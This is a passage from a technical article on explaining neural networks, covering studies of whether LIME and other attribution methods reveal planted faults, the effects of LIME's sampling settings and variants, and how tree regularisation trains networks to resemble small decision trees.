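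The methods were less clearly able to reveal wrong training labels. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, the explanations for the mislabelled images looked much the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 across the methods.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, questioned the background test. They found that a network trained on those images could be highly accurate using the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that put all its weight on the background was not necessarily correct. To avoid this problem, they randomly gave photos of similar bird species one of two labels, then altered every photo that had one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Nothing else in the photos predicted the label, so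 an accurate network had to be using the alteration.

They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them reached more than 95% accuracy. For those networks, a correct explanation would put nearly all its weight on the altered region. None of the five methods they tested, including LIME, did so consistently. The best, an attribution method based on game theory called SHAP, put an average of 69% of its weight in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Ribeiro, the LIME paper's lead author, also co-wrote this paper.

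Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME has difficulty explaining a prediction based on something missing, as when a network predicts one species because a photo has no watermark. LIME works by covering patches of the photo, which can easily hide a watermark but is a poor way to add one. They also suggest that LIME could miss a faint alteration when it divides a photo into patches.

These tests compare maps by calculation, but in 2020 Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. They saw explanations from three gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, but none from LIME. Median ratings for a network that relied on backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the method, compared with 4, 4 and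 3 for a sound network. Most participants noticed that the explanations highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the network anyway.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then looked at faults that the viewer has not been told about. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. They tested four gradient-based methods; TCAV, which measures reliance on a concept the user supplies; and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. They did not test LIME.

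The gradient-based methods generally highlighted the tag when an image contained it, even for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

The 2022 study also had 200 participants, only some of whom were warned which faults to look for. Those who saw predictions alone gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 out of 5. Among participants who had not been warned, explanations lowered the median to 3, so no method led them to clearly reject the network. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV can test for the tag only if somebody has already thought of it, so this result does not show that TCAV can discover an unknown fault.

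Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 networks with a planted fault and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations. On one set of simple shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time using maps from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. It succeeded even on images without the planted fault, where a person would see nothing unusual. However, it had learned from dozens of networks with that fault, and somebody looking for an unknown fault would not have such networks to train on.

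A more recent result also casts doubt on some of the apparent successes. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the data. In one, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it was equally common on both, and in the third there were no watermarks. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whichever version the network had been trained on. The watermark's presence in an image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much weight its area received, while whether it had predicted the class during training explained at most 3%. The methods seem to have responded mainly to the watermark's sharp edges. LIME was not among the five methods and works differently, so it may not share the problem.

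| Study | Planted fault | LIME in the computed tests? | Explanations shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | backgrounds, wrong labels | yes | three gradient-based methods |
| Zhou and colleagues | watermarks, blur and other alterations | yes | none |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | tag, stripes, blur | no | one gradient-based method, TCAV, influence functions |
| Cardozo and colleagues | square, stripe, noise | no | none |
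| Clark and colleagues | watermark | no | none |

None of these studies tested whether people could use LIME to find an unknown fault. Results for other methods give reason to doubt that they could, but can't settle the question for LIME.

### Whether people understand the output

Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, tested whether people could understand LIME's output. They applied LIME to four models, none of them a neural network, that predicted whether it would rain the next day in Australia. Six people, three of whom knew some machine learning, looked at LIME's standard display for tabular data, which has a chart of the predicted probabilities, a chart of feature weights and a list of the feature values.

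Only one of the six people could say why the model had made its prediction. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated how well they could interpret the result at 3.7 on average, and at 7.7 after an explanation of the charts. These are self-ratings from a very small sample. Still, the confusion was understandable, because in one example the weight for afternoon humidity was 0.31, larger than the 0.21 probability of rain it was supposed to help explain. LIME's weights add up only when the constant term and the weights on the other side are included, which a newcomer has no way of knowing.

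The instruction also covered R², which measures how well the surrogate fits. Four participants then noticed that R² was low and questioned whether the prediction was reliable, though a low R² casts doubt only on the explanation.

### Recent uses on medical networks

Researchers now often apply LIME to neural networks for medical images, and it sometimes reveals a possible fault. *Explainable Split-Learning-Based Framework for Accurate Pulmonary Nodule Classification*, from 2026, applied LIME and another method, Grad-CAM, to networks that classified lung nodules as benign or malignant. Two families of networks performed well at recognising malignant cases. In the example images, however, the explanations for both families highlighted structures near the edge of the lung and did not consistently highlight the nodule. One version also gave a benign case a 0.74 probability of being malignant.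 The explanations provide a reason to investigate that the accuracy figures do not, although the tissue around a nodule could conceivably help to show whether it is malignant.

*Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, describes a model that had classified one high-risk patient as low-risk. LIME indicated that the model had given too much weight to a normal resting heart trace and too little to a raised level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A cardiologist could make sense of that explanation, but LIME had helped to explain an error that was already known.

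Other studies use LIME as evidence that a model is working properly. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, also from 2026, divided photos of skin into 50 patches, found that the influential ones lay on the lesion, and concluded that the model was using the right features. This finding is evidence against some faults, such as reliance on an object at the edge of the photo, but not against reliance on something irrelevant within the lesion, such as the lighting. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from the same year, criticises several brain-imaging studies for presenting LIME explanations without validating them, and notes that in one study the explanations often changed from run to run.

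Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, developers train another one that has to use a known feature and check that the chosen method highlights it. For the lung networks, developers could add a small mark to the malignant training scans and see whether LIME highlights it. If it didn't, they would have good reason not to be reassured by a LIME map that shows no fault in the real network, but even a successful test would only cover faults similar to the mark.

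Another approach is to identify possible shortcuts automatically and then test each one. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions, uses AI models to describe them, and gives people a list of recurring themes to check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does not use attributions. A language model proposes patterns in the training texts, such as the presence of a certain word, and statistical tests keep those associated with a particular label. The system then edits each pattern out of real examples while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

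They tried this on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. Both had learned from the same data, so finding a spurious pattern in the data would not have shown which model used it.

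## How LIME's sampling shapes the answer, and attempts to fix it

LIME's weights depend on the model it explains, and also on how LIME divides the input into pieces, which copies it draws and how much each copy counts. Someone looking for a fault in a network needs to know how much of the answer comes from these choices. One way to find out is to test LIME on a model that people already understand. If LIME misrepresents a linear model, there seems little reason to trust it on a neural network.

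### Ranges that hide an important input

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the weights that LIME's default procedure for tables produces when it explains simple models. They proved that these weights approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, provided the model's outputs are bounded. An input that the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is linear, LIME's weight for each input is proportional to the model's own weight for it.

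The factor of proportionality can cause trouble, because LIME's weight compares the patient's range with the others. If the model's weight for an input is λ, then

LIME's weight = λ × (average value in the patient's range − mean of the averages in the other ranges).

Suppose the training values of an input are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the patient's value is 1. The result depends on how many ranges LIME uses:

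| Number of ranges | Patient's range | Average in that range | Mean of the other averages | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default) | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33λ |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five ranges, the input disappears from the explanation however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on a linear model with ten inputs, where going from four ranges to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

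The problem can still occur with the default of four ranges. If the averages in the four ranges are 0, 1, 3 and 8, a patient in the third range gets a weight of zero, because the mean of the other three averages is also 3. Many laboratory results are skewed in roughly this way, with a few very high values.

Any two patients whose values all fall in the same ranges also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ. Two nearly identical patients on either side of a range boundary can get quite different explanations.

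The theory is also encouraging for text and images in simple cases. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's explanations for text make sense when the model is linear or a simple decision tree. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that if the model is smooth, the weight LIME gives a patch resembles the total that Integrated Gradients assigns to the patch's pixels. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference picture to the real one. These results don't cover how LIME behaves on a large network whose output changes abruptly.

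### Kernel width

An earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied a simplified version of LIME. This version measures the distance between the actual values of two records, whereas the LIME software counts how many inputs have moved to another range. It also assumes that the training data follow a bell curve. For a linear model, the weights are again proportional to the slopes of the model's output, but here the factor depends on the kernel width.

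Their example is a model with ten inputs that computes 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ and ignores the other eight. At a width of 1, LIME gives the first input a weight of 11.4 and the second a weight of −4.1, although the model relies on them equally. At a width of 0.53, the second input's weight falls to zero while the first input's weight does not.

The cause is much the same as with the ranges. Changing the width changes how much each copy counts, and at one critical width the weighted average of an input is the same inside the patient's range as outside it. LIME then has no difference to attribute to the range and gives it a weight of zero. For an input with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a patient whose value is 0.5, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a critical width of about 0.70.

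Their later analysis found that this cannot happen in the default software. If the model is linear, the kernel width has no effect on the weights, but it does matter for other models. When they explained a smooth non-linear model trained on wine data, one input's weight changed sign as the width varied, so a reader would conclude that the input counted for or against the prediction depending on the width.

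Garreau and von Luxburg recommend fairly large widths and consider the default for tables satisfactory. The price is that the explanation becomes less local. With an extremely wide kernel and four ranges, an input's weight approaches

4/3 × (average output when the input is in the patient's range − average output over all copies).

The other inputs now vary freely over the whole dataset, so two patients with the same breathing rate would get the same weight for it, however different they were otherwise. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) argues that the default is already too wide to count as local.

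### Different answers for nearly the same input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, examined how much explanations change when the input barely does. They argued that an explanation of a model's behaviour near a point should stay roughly the same close to that point. To test this, they searched within a small distance of each input for the neighbour that gave the largest value of

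(change in the explanation) / (change in the input).

In an example with two inputs, LIME's explanations of a linear classifier were stable, but those of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Slight noise added to an image of a handwritten digit hardly changed the network's probability for the digit, but it changed LIME's explanation dramatically. LIME was among the most sensitive of the seven methods compared on digits.

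This ratio comes from a search for the worst case, so it doesn't indicate how often a user would see such a change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also acknowledge a problem with their own test. If a model reacts to background noise, an accurate explanation may have to change with the noise. They think that is reasonable when the purpose is debugging, but they would ask for explanations steadier than the model when the purpose is to understand the phenomenon behind the data.

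Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) give more typical figures in *ABLE*. They trained three kinds of neural network on each of six datasets, added a little noise to test examples, and compared LIME's five most important inputs before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four inputs score 4/6, or 0.67.

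LIME averaged 0.878 across the 18 networks, but that average includes a dataset with only six inputs, where any two lists of five must share at least four and the score cannot fall below 0.67. On a forest cover dataset with 54 inputs, LIME scored 0.311 for one of the networks, which corresponds to two or three shared inputs out of five.

LIME's explanations of the same input can differ between runs, because each run draws new copies. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME twice on one photo with 16,384 copies each time, and the two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4.

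Tan and colleagues blame the kernel. In their version, *D*² is the number of missing patches and the kernel width is 0.25, so a copy missing one patch has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one nine-millionth. If the photo has 20 patches, a copy missing ten has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Switching patches on and off at random produces only about two copies in 100,000 with at most one patch missing, so even 16,384 draws will often include none. The copies then hardly count in the fit, so the penalty on large coefficients dominates and pulls them towards zero, and the estimates take far more copies to settle.

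This collapse depends on the distance measure, though. With the software's usual cosine distance, a picture missing half its patches still has a weight of about 0.50.

More copies generally reduce the sampling error. *Explaining the Explainer* gives a bound on this error that shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the bound takes four times as many. This partly answers the question Ribeiro and colleagues left open about how many copies are enough, but it concerns only the noise. More copies bring LIME closer to the answer its settings imply, but that answer can still describe the model poorly.

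*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of California house prices. The weights from ordinary LIME were almost identical from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.999 out of 1. Yet the surrogates had an average R² of only 0.297, so they reproduced less than a third of the variation in the network's predictions. A user who repeated the explanation to check it would have gained false confidence in it.

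### Copies that resemble no real case

A text with missing words is visibly artificial, but the copies LIME makes of a table row look like ordinary records even when they describe people who could not exist. Such copies can arise because LIME draws each input separately, which loses any close link between inputs in the training data.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect of ignoring correlations between features when sampling. In a dataset of breast tumours, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them separately, 66.4% of the copies were unusually far from any real tumour, by a standard that about a tenth of real tumours would also fail. Preserving the correlation cut this to 11.7%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, preserving the correlation made almost no difference.

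Some copies are impossible, not just unusual. Burger added bell-shaped noise to five numerical inputs from US census records, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, and preserving the correlations between inputs did not help. Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, the noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative three quarters of the time. There were no violations when Burger instead reused real records from people similar to the one in question.

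Burger wrote these samplers separately, so the 73% is not an error rate for LIME. LIME's own sampler broke the constraints in only 0.2% of copies, on a different set of six inputs that left out capital gains and losses. But a test for unusual records flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies, compared with 10.1% of real people's records. Burger had also switched off LIME's division of inputs into ranges. With it on, LIME keeps each input between its smallest and largest training values, but still combines inputs without accounting for how they are related.

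Unusual copies matter because a network has had little or no training on such cases, and LIME fits its surrogate to whatever the network outputs there. Burger points out that these copies do not prove an explanation is wrong, and that they might even be useful for studying how a model handles strange inputs. But they are a poor basis for explaining how the model treats ordinary patients.

Photos have a similar problem, because the effect of removing a patch depends a great deal on what replaces it. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photo that Inception gave an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When they kept one patch and filled each of the others with its average colour, the probability was still 77%. Average colours can preserve the edges of objects, so much of the dog may have remained visible. When they used black instead, the network's top two predictions were Siberian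 husky at 59% and chihuahua at 17%.

### A good fit in the wrong place

Even with sensible copies, a surrogate may match the model well on average but badly where it matters. Burger tested this with a small neural network on an artificial problem with two inputs, choosing 50 points to explain where the network was almost undecided between two classes. Around each point, Burger fitted a logistic model (a linear model whose output is converted to a probability) and measured the average squared difference between its probabilities and the network's.

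The squared disagreement was 0.109 near the explained point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so the large errors there hardly affected the overall figure. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by an average of 0.19.

Burger's experiment did not use LIME's fitting procedure. It fitted logistic models and, unlike LIME, gave no extra weight to copies near the original. Points on the border between classes are also probably among the hardest to approximate. The result is still relevant to LIME because LIME's usual R² is also an average over many copies, most of which may be far from the original.

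Only the last of Burger's three experiments used LIME's own weighting and fitting. The model was a random forest trained on six census inputs, and Burger explained 250 of its predictions with several sets of copies. Most of these sets came from real records of similar people. In some sets, Burger shuffled the columns to break the links between inputs. Burger then compared each surrogate with the forest on 50 other real people.

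| Source of the copies | Squared disagreement | Change in the weights | Most important input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| The same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.052 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.247 | 90.0% |

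Shuffling all the columns changed the most important input in a fifth of the explanations but left the fidelity almost the same. Two surrogates can therefore match a model almost equally well but differ on which input matters most, so measuring fidelity cannot settle which one to believe.

With LIME's own sampler, the weights changed much more and fidelity got worse too. That sampler differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. The comparison also favours the other samplers somewhat, since Burger scored every surrogate on the kind of real records those samplers draw from.

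### Drawing better copies

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LIME. Knab and colleagues sort the problems these variants address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and warn that solving one can make another worse.

GLIME draws copies close to the original more often, instead of giving them more weight. In Tan and colleagues' setting, each missing patch multiplies a copy's weight in LIME by e^(−1/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. GLIME gets the same answer by keeping each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 73% when σ is 1, and counting all copies equally. No copy has negligible weight, and Tan and colleagues prove that the explanation's weights settle much faster. They also propose versions that add small random changes to the input, which avoids choosing a colour to fill the missing patches.

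In Khadka and colleagues' tests on tabular data, GLIME had an average stability of 0.903, compared with LIME's 0.878. Both had an average R² of 0.502, which is unsurprising because GLIME mainly reaches LIME's answer with less noise. The user still has to choose GLIME's kernel width. At a width of 0.25, GLIME's sampling formula removes any given patch only once in about nine million draws, so nearly every copy would be identical to the original photo.

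ABLE, Khadka and colleagues' own method, looks for copies near the model's decision boundary, where its predicted class changes. It works in three steps:

1. It adds slight noise to the input to get a set of nearby points.
2. It changes each point just enough to flip the predicted class, then changes the result just enough to flip it back. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary.
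3. It fits a logistic model to all the pairs.

The best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was small, so part of the advantage may come from an easier test. Three of the four versions need the model's gradients, so they don't work on a model that only returns predictions. The fourth works on such models and had an average R² of 0.831.

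Unlike LIME's weights, ABLE's describe the nearest place where the decision would change, which may be far from a patient for whom the network is very confident. This may be more useful to a doctor who wants to know what would change the prediction, but it explains less about why the probability is 85% and not 95%.

### Replacing the linear surrogate

Better copies cannot help a linear surrogate represent an interaction, as the "not bad" example showed. Sokol and Flach's dog photo also contains an interaction. LIME gave the photo's two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3, but adding the second patch to a picture that already contained the first raised the probability by only 4 percentage points, because the first had already produced most of the increase.

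Shrestha and colleagues replace the straight line with a set of hinges. A hinge is a function that stays at zero up to some threshold and then rises steadily, so the surrogate could let FiO2 affect its prediction only above 60%. Products of hinges can represent interactions. Their method, HF-LIME, also draws its copies directly from a region around the input. Across five datasets, three types of model and several kernel widths, its typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's.

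Much of that improvement seems to come from the copies. An earlier method called LEMON, which uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, had an error 47.0% lower than LIME's. The hinges still made a clear difference, but they give the user more to read. Shrestha and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data. The user must also still choose the kernel width, and HF-LIME's errors varied considerably with it.

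Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the copies, then convert it into a small neural network with the same structure. Each yes-or-no test becomes a gradual transition, and further training adjusts the cutoffs. On the California house prices, this raised the average R² from 0.297 to 0.960. On housing data from Ames, Iowa, it did worse than the linear surrogate, with 0.713 against 0.865.

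The more flexible surrogate was also less consistent. On images of digits, the similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.980 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest this variation may help someone find a better explanation. That seems optimistic, since a user with two different explanations of the same prediction still has to choose between them. Gradual transitions also make a tree harder to follow by hand, because an input near a cutoff goes partly down both branches.

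LIME explains each class separately, so its explanations for "husky" and "Eskimo dog" may be hard to reconcile. LIMEtree fits a single tree of ordinary yes-or-no tests, whose end points give the probabilities of several classes at once. A user can follow its branches to see which image patches would have to be removed for the prediction to change. Sokol and Flach show that under certain conditions the tree matches the model perfectly.

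Perfect fidelity can require a large tree. The dog photo has 11 patches, each either shown or filled with a colour, which makes 2,048 versions. If the model treats every version differently, the tree would need 2,048 end points. Even then, the match would cover only those versions, not other photos of dogs or the same photo with a different filling colour.

### Removing the randomness, or measuring it

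Another group of variants keeps the linear surrogate but addresses the randomness of LIME's sampling. One of these, DLIME, removes the randomness entirely. According to Khadka and colleagues, it clusters the training records and picks those near the input by a fixed rule, so repeated runs give identical results. Unlike ordinary LIME for text and images, it needs access to training data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that it may miss subtle patterns. There may also be few records near an unusual patient, who is often the one a doctor most wants to ask about.

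S-LIME still draws copies at random, but it can draw more when the explanation has not yet stabilised. According to Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's summary, its effectiveness varies with the type of model. Drawing more copies also cannot fix some problems, such as a range that hides an important input.

BayLIME lets the user state in advance roughly what the weights should be and how confident the user is in them, then combines this prior with the evidence from the copies. If the prior and the copies carry equal confidence, the final weight lies halfway between them. The results vary less between runs because the prior is always the same. But a wrong prior skews every run in the same direction, and a doctor who expects the network to rely on blood oxygen could get an explanation that partly reflects that expectation. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) presents a similarly named method, BayesLIME,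 which uses Bayesian statistics to model the uncertainty in an explanation. It is useful to know that a weight is uncertain, but a narrow margin of error would only mean that LIME had estimated its own answer precisely, given its settings.

All of these methods can make LIME more repeatable, and so can fixing the random seed, which takes no extra effort. Repeatability is useful, particularly if an outside reviewer needs to reproduce an explanation, but it does not make the explanation more faithful to the model.

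### Text generated by language models

LIME needs a number to explain. A classifier provides one, but a language model returns text, so anyone who wants to know which words of a prompt led to an answer must first define a score. One option is the probability that the model would give the same answer to an altered prompt, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the short units in which the model produces text. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its score is 0.36, and if deleting a word from the prompt halves the second probability, the score drops to 0.18. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so it makes sense to use its logarithm. This score penalises a change of wording as much as a change of meaning. Another option is to let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original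 answer, but the result depends on the similarity measure, and the answers may vary from run to run even when the prompt does not. A narrower score, such as whether the answer recommends a certain drug, is easier to interpret but ignores everything else in the answer. Each score can give a different explanation for the same prompt, and the user must still choose the pieces, copies and kernel width.

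## How tree regularisation trains a network to resemble a small decision tree

If no simple model fits a network well near a particular patient, a LIME user can try other altered copies of the patient's data or another kind of surrogate, but the network stays just as hard to describe. Tree regularisation instead changes the network by training it to resemble a small decision tree.

In the 2021 journal version of their 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues explain that ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so it would produce a network that a small tree can imitate only by luck. Distilling a tree from an ordinary network therefore tends to produce either a tree too large to follow or one that oversimplifies the network. Tree regularisation relies on there being a more readable network that predicts about as well, and some tasks may have no such network.

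### What the penalty measures

Here the penalty in the training cost is a quantity called APL:

total cost = prediction error + λ × APL

APL is the average path length, the mean number of yes-or-no tests a decision tree applies before it reaches a prediction. The tree is one distilled from the network, so every change to the network's weights calls for a new tree. Wu and colleagues compute APL as follows:

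1. Run the network on a fixed set of training examples and turn each probability into a yes or a no.
2. Fit a decision tree to those answers, not to the recorded outcomes.
3. Prune the tree, which means removing branches that make no useful difference.
4. Count the tests that each example goes through, and take the mean.

The invented ventilator tree from the first section tests FiO2, then breathing rate, then blood oxygen. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients leave the tree after one test, 30 after two and 10 after three. Then

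APL = (60 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 100 = 1.5.

APL depends on the patients as well as the tree. The same tree has an APL of 2.5 in a sicker ward, where 10 patients leave it after one test, 30 after two and 60 after three.

Wu and colleagues chose APL because it counts the steps a person would take to reach a typical prediction by hand. They suggest that people may be able to follow a tree with an APL of up to 10, but that one above 20 would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to follow.

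Wu and colleagues penalised APL rather than the total number of tests because they did not want to penalise a tree heavily for handling a few unusual cases in detail. Suppose the 10 patients who reach the third test go instead into a branch with seven tests, of which each patient meets three. The tree then has nine tests instead of three, but APL rises only from 1.5 to 1.7. Wu and colleagues also tried penalising the total number of tests, but this worked less well. As λ increased, training tended to jump from an accurate network with long paths to a poor one with short paths.

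The drawback is that a low APL can hide long paths for a few patients.

The penalty can also miss some complexity. The tree-fitting step requires a minimum number of examples at each end point, which was 1,000 for the sepsis data. That data has about 100,000 examples, each covering one hour of a patient's stay. If the network followed a special rule in only a few hundred of those hours, the tree could not give that rule its own end point, and the penalty would do little to discourage the rule.

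### Choosing λ

The value of λ decides how much accuracy training will give up for a shorter path. Here are three invented networks and their total costs:

| Network | Prediction error | APL | Cost at λ = 0.001 | Cost at λ = 0.01 | Cost at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but complicated | 0.30 | 12 | 0.312 | 0.42 | 1.50 |
| Slightly less accurate, simpler | 0.32 | 4 | 0.324 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
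| Same answer for everyone | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The complicated network has the lowest total loss at the smallest λ, and the simpler one does at the middle value. At the largest λ, the lowest total loss comes from a useless network that gives every patient the same answer, because its tree has no tests and its APL is therefore zero.

The useful range of λ can be narrow. In 2017, Wu and colleagues trained networks on artificial sequences and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Raising λ from 7,000 to 10,000 cut APL from 22.5 to 3.4, but AUC fell from 0.944 to 0.828. (These values of λ are large partly because the paper's formula adds up the errors over all the examples.) A developer therefore has to train many networks at different values of λ and choose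 one by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a readable tree.

### Why training cannot use APL directly

Training relies on the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the cost would change if each weight rose slightly. APL's slopes don't show which way to move a weight, because they are zero almost everywhere and undefined elsewhere. A tiny change to one weight usually switches no prediction between yes and no, so the tree and its APL stay the same and the slope is zero. A slightly larger change may flip one prediction. The tree-fitting procedure might then choose a different first test, and APL could jump from 1.5 to 1.8. The slope is undefined at that jump.

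Some methods can minimise a quantity without a gradient. Wu and colleagues tried estimating the slopes by nudging the inputs, and also tried a search method that compares the quantity's values at several sets of weights. These approaches either were unreasonably slow or got stuck at results that depended on the starting point.

### The path-length estimator

Tree regularisation solves this with a second network, the path-length estimator, which takes all the main network's weights and estimates the APL. Unlike the true APL, this estimate changes smoothly as the weights change, so it has a slope for every weight. Training then minimises the prediction error plus λ times the estimated APL.

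The estimator learns from pairs, each consisting of one full set of weights and the true APL that the tree-fitting procedure finds for it. Training the main network produces these pairs as a by-product, because every step yields a new set of weights. The whole process is a loop:

1. Train the main network for a while, storing its weights and their true APL as it goes.
2. Fit the estimator to the stored pairs by making the squared gap between estimated and true APL as small as possible.
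3. Continue training the main network, with the estimator supplying the penalty.
4. After a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), fit the estimator again to more recent pairs.

For the medical tasks in 2017, Wu and colleagues refitted the estimator every 25 epochs, typically using 100 stored pairs and some additional ones.

One hundred pairs is very little data for training the estimator. The version of the ventilator network with a 100-number summary has 41,400 weights, and the estimator takes all of them as inputs. Although it has only a single hidden layer of 25 units, it therefore has more than a million weights of its own. It cannot learn from 100 pairs how APL depends on the main network's weights in general. It probably works because it only has to be roughly right near their current values. A larger estimator with 100 hidden units did worse. It predicted APL extremely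 well for a few rounds and then deteriorated quickly.

Early in training there are hardly any pairs of weights and APL to learn from. Wu and colleagues made more by drawing random sets of weights and computing their APL, and by training several copies of the network from different starting points without the penalty.

Later in training there are plenty of pairs, but the old ones become misleading because the effect of one weight on the tree depends on the other weights. Early on, raising a certain weight might add a bend to the network's decision boundary and so lengthen the tree. Once the other weights have changed, raising the same weight might straighten the boundary, and an estimator fitted to the early pairs would push the weight in the wrong direction. The estimator therefore learns only from a moving window of recent pairs. Pairs go out of date sooner when training takes large steps.

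Wu and colleagues acknowledge that using an estimator leaves tree regularisation without the theoretical guarantees that simpler penalties have. They refit the estimator often to correct its errors. Any remaining errors may lead to a worse network, but they can't make the final tree look shorter than it is, because the estimator is used only during training. Once training ends, anyone can fit a real tree to the finished network and count its tests.

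### The parabola demonstration

To show what the penalty does to a network, Wu and colleagues used a task with only two inputs, *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1. A point is positive if it lies above the U-shaped parabola *y* = 5(*x* − 0.5)² + 0.4. They drew 500 points, held out 30% of them for testing, and flipped a tenth of the labels near the curve to make the network more likely to fit noise. The network had layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task needs.

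They trained it with each of three penalties, at many strengths: L1 (used in lasso), L2 (used in ridge regression) and the tree penalty.

| Penalty | Shape of the decision boundary | At high strength |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | sharp corners | nearly straight, inaccurate |
| L2 | rounded | nearly straight, inaccurate |
| Tree | horizontal and vertical segments | box-like, can still be accurate |

The tree penalty leads to horizontal and vertical segments because each test in a decision tree compares one input with one cutoff. A test such as "is *y* above 0.49?" produces a horizontal line, and a test on *x* produces a vertical one.

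This works well here because a small decision tree can classify most of the square correctly. A tree that calls a point positive when *y* is above 0.49 and *x* is between 0.24 and 0.76 needs three tests, has an APL of about 1.9 for evenly spread points, and is right for about 93% of the square. The best horizontal line is right for only 78%, compared with 72% for calling every point negative. In the experiment, networks with an APL between 0 and 5 had a higher AUC with the tree penalty than with L1 or L2.

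Boxes approximate the parabola well, but they may not suit the boundaries in other tasks. Suppose whether a patient needs a ventilator depended on the ratio of blood oxygen to FiO2. The true boundary would then be a slanted line, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps. A strong tree penalty would push the network away from this rule even though it is simple and correct. The developers could avoid the problem by adding the ratio as an input, but only if they knew that it mattered.

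The tree also needs inputs that people understand, but these can differ from the network's inputs. In their experiments on small images, Wu and colleagues gave the network individual pixels and the tree the average brightness of boxes of various sizes. They doubt that such simple boxes would be enough for richer photographs.

### A separate tree for each group

For some tasks, no single tree is both small and faithful to an accurate network. A strong penalty then makes the network too inaccurate, and a weak one leaves the tree too large to read. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by dividing the inputs into groups and fitting a separate tree to a single network's predictions in each group. For the intensive care data, physicians suggested grouping patients by a score for organ failure or by the type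 of care unit.

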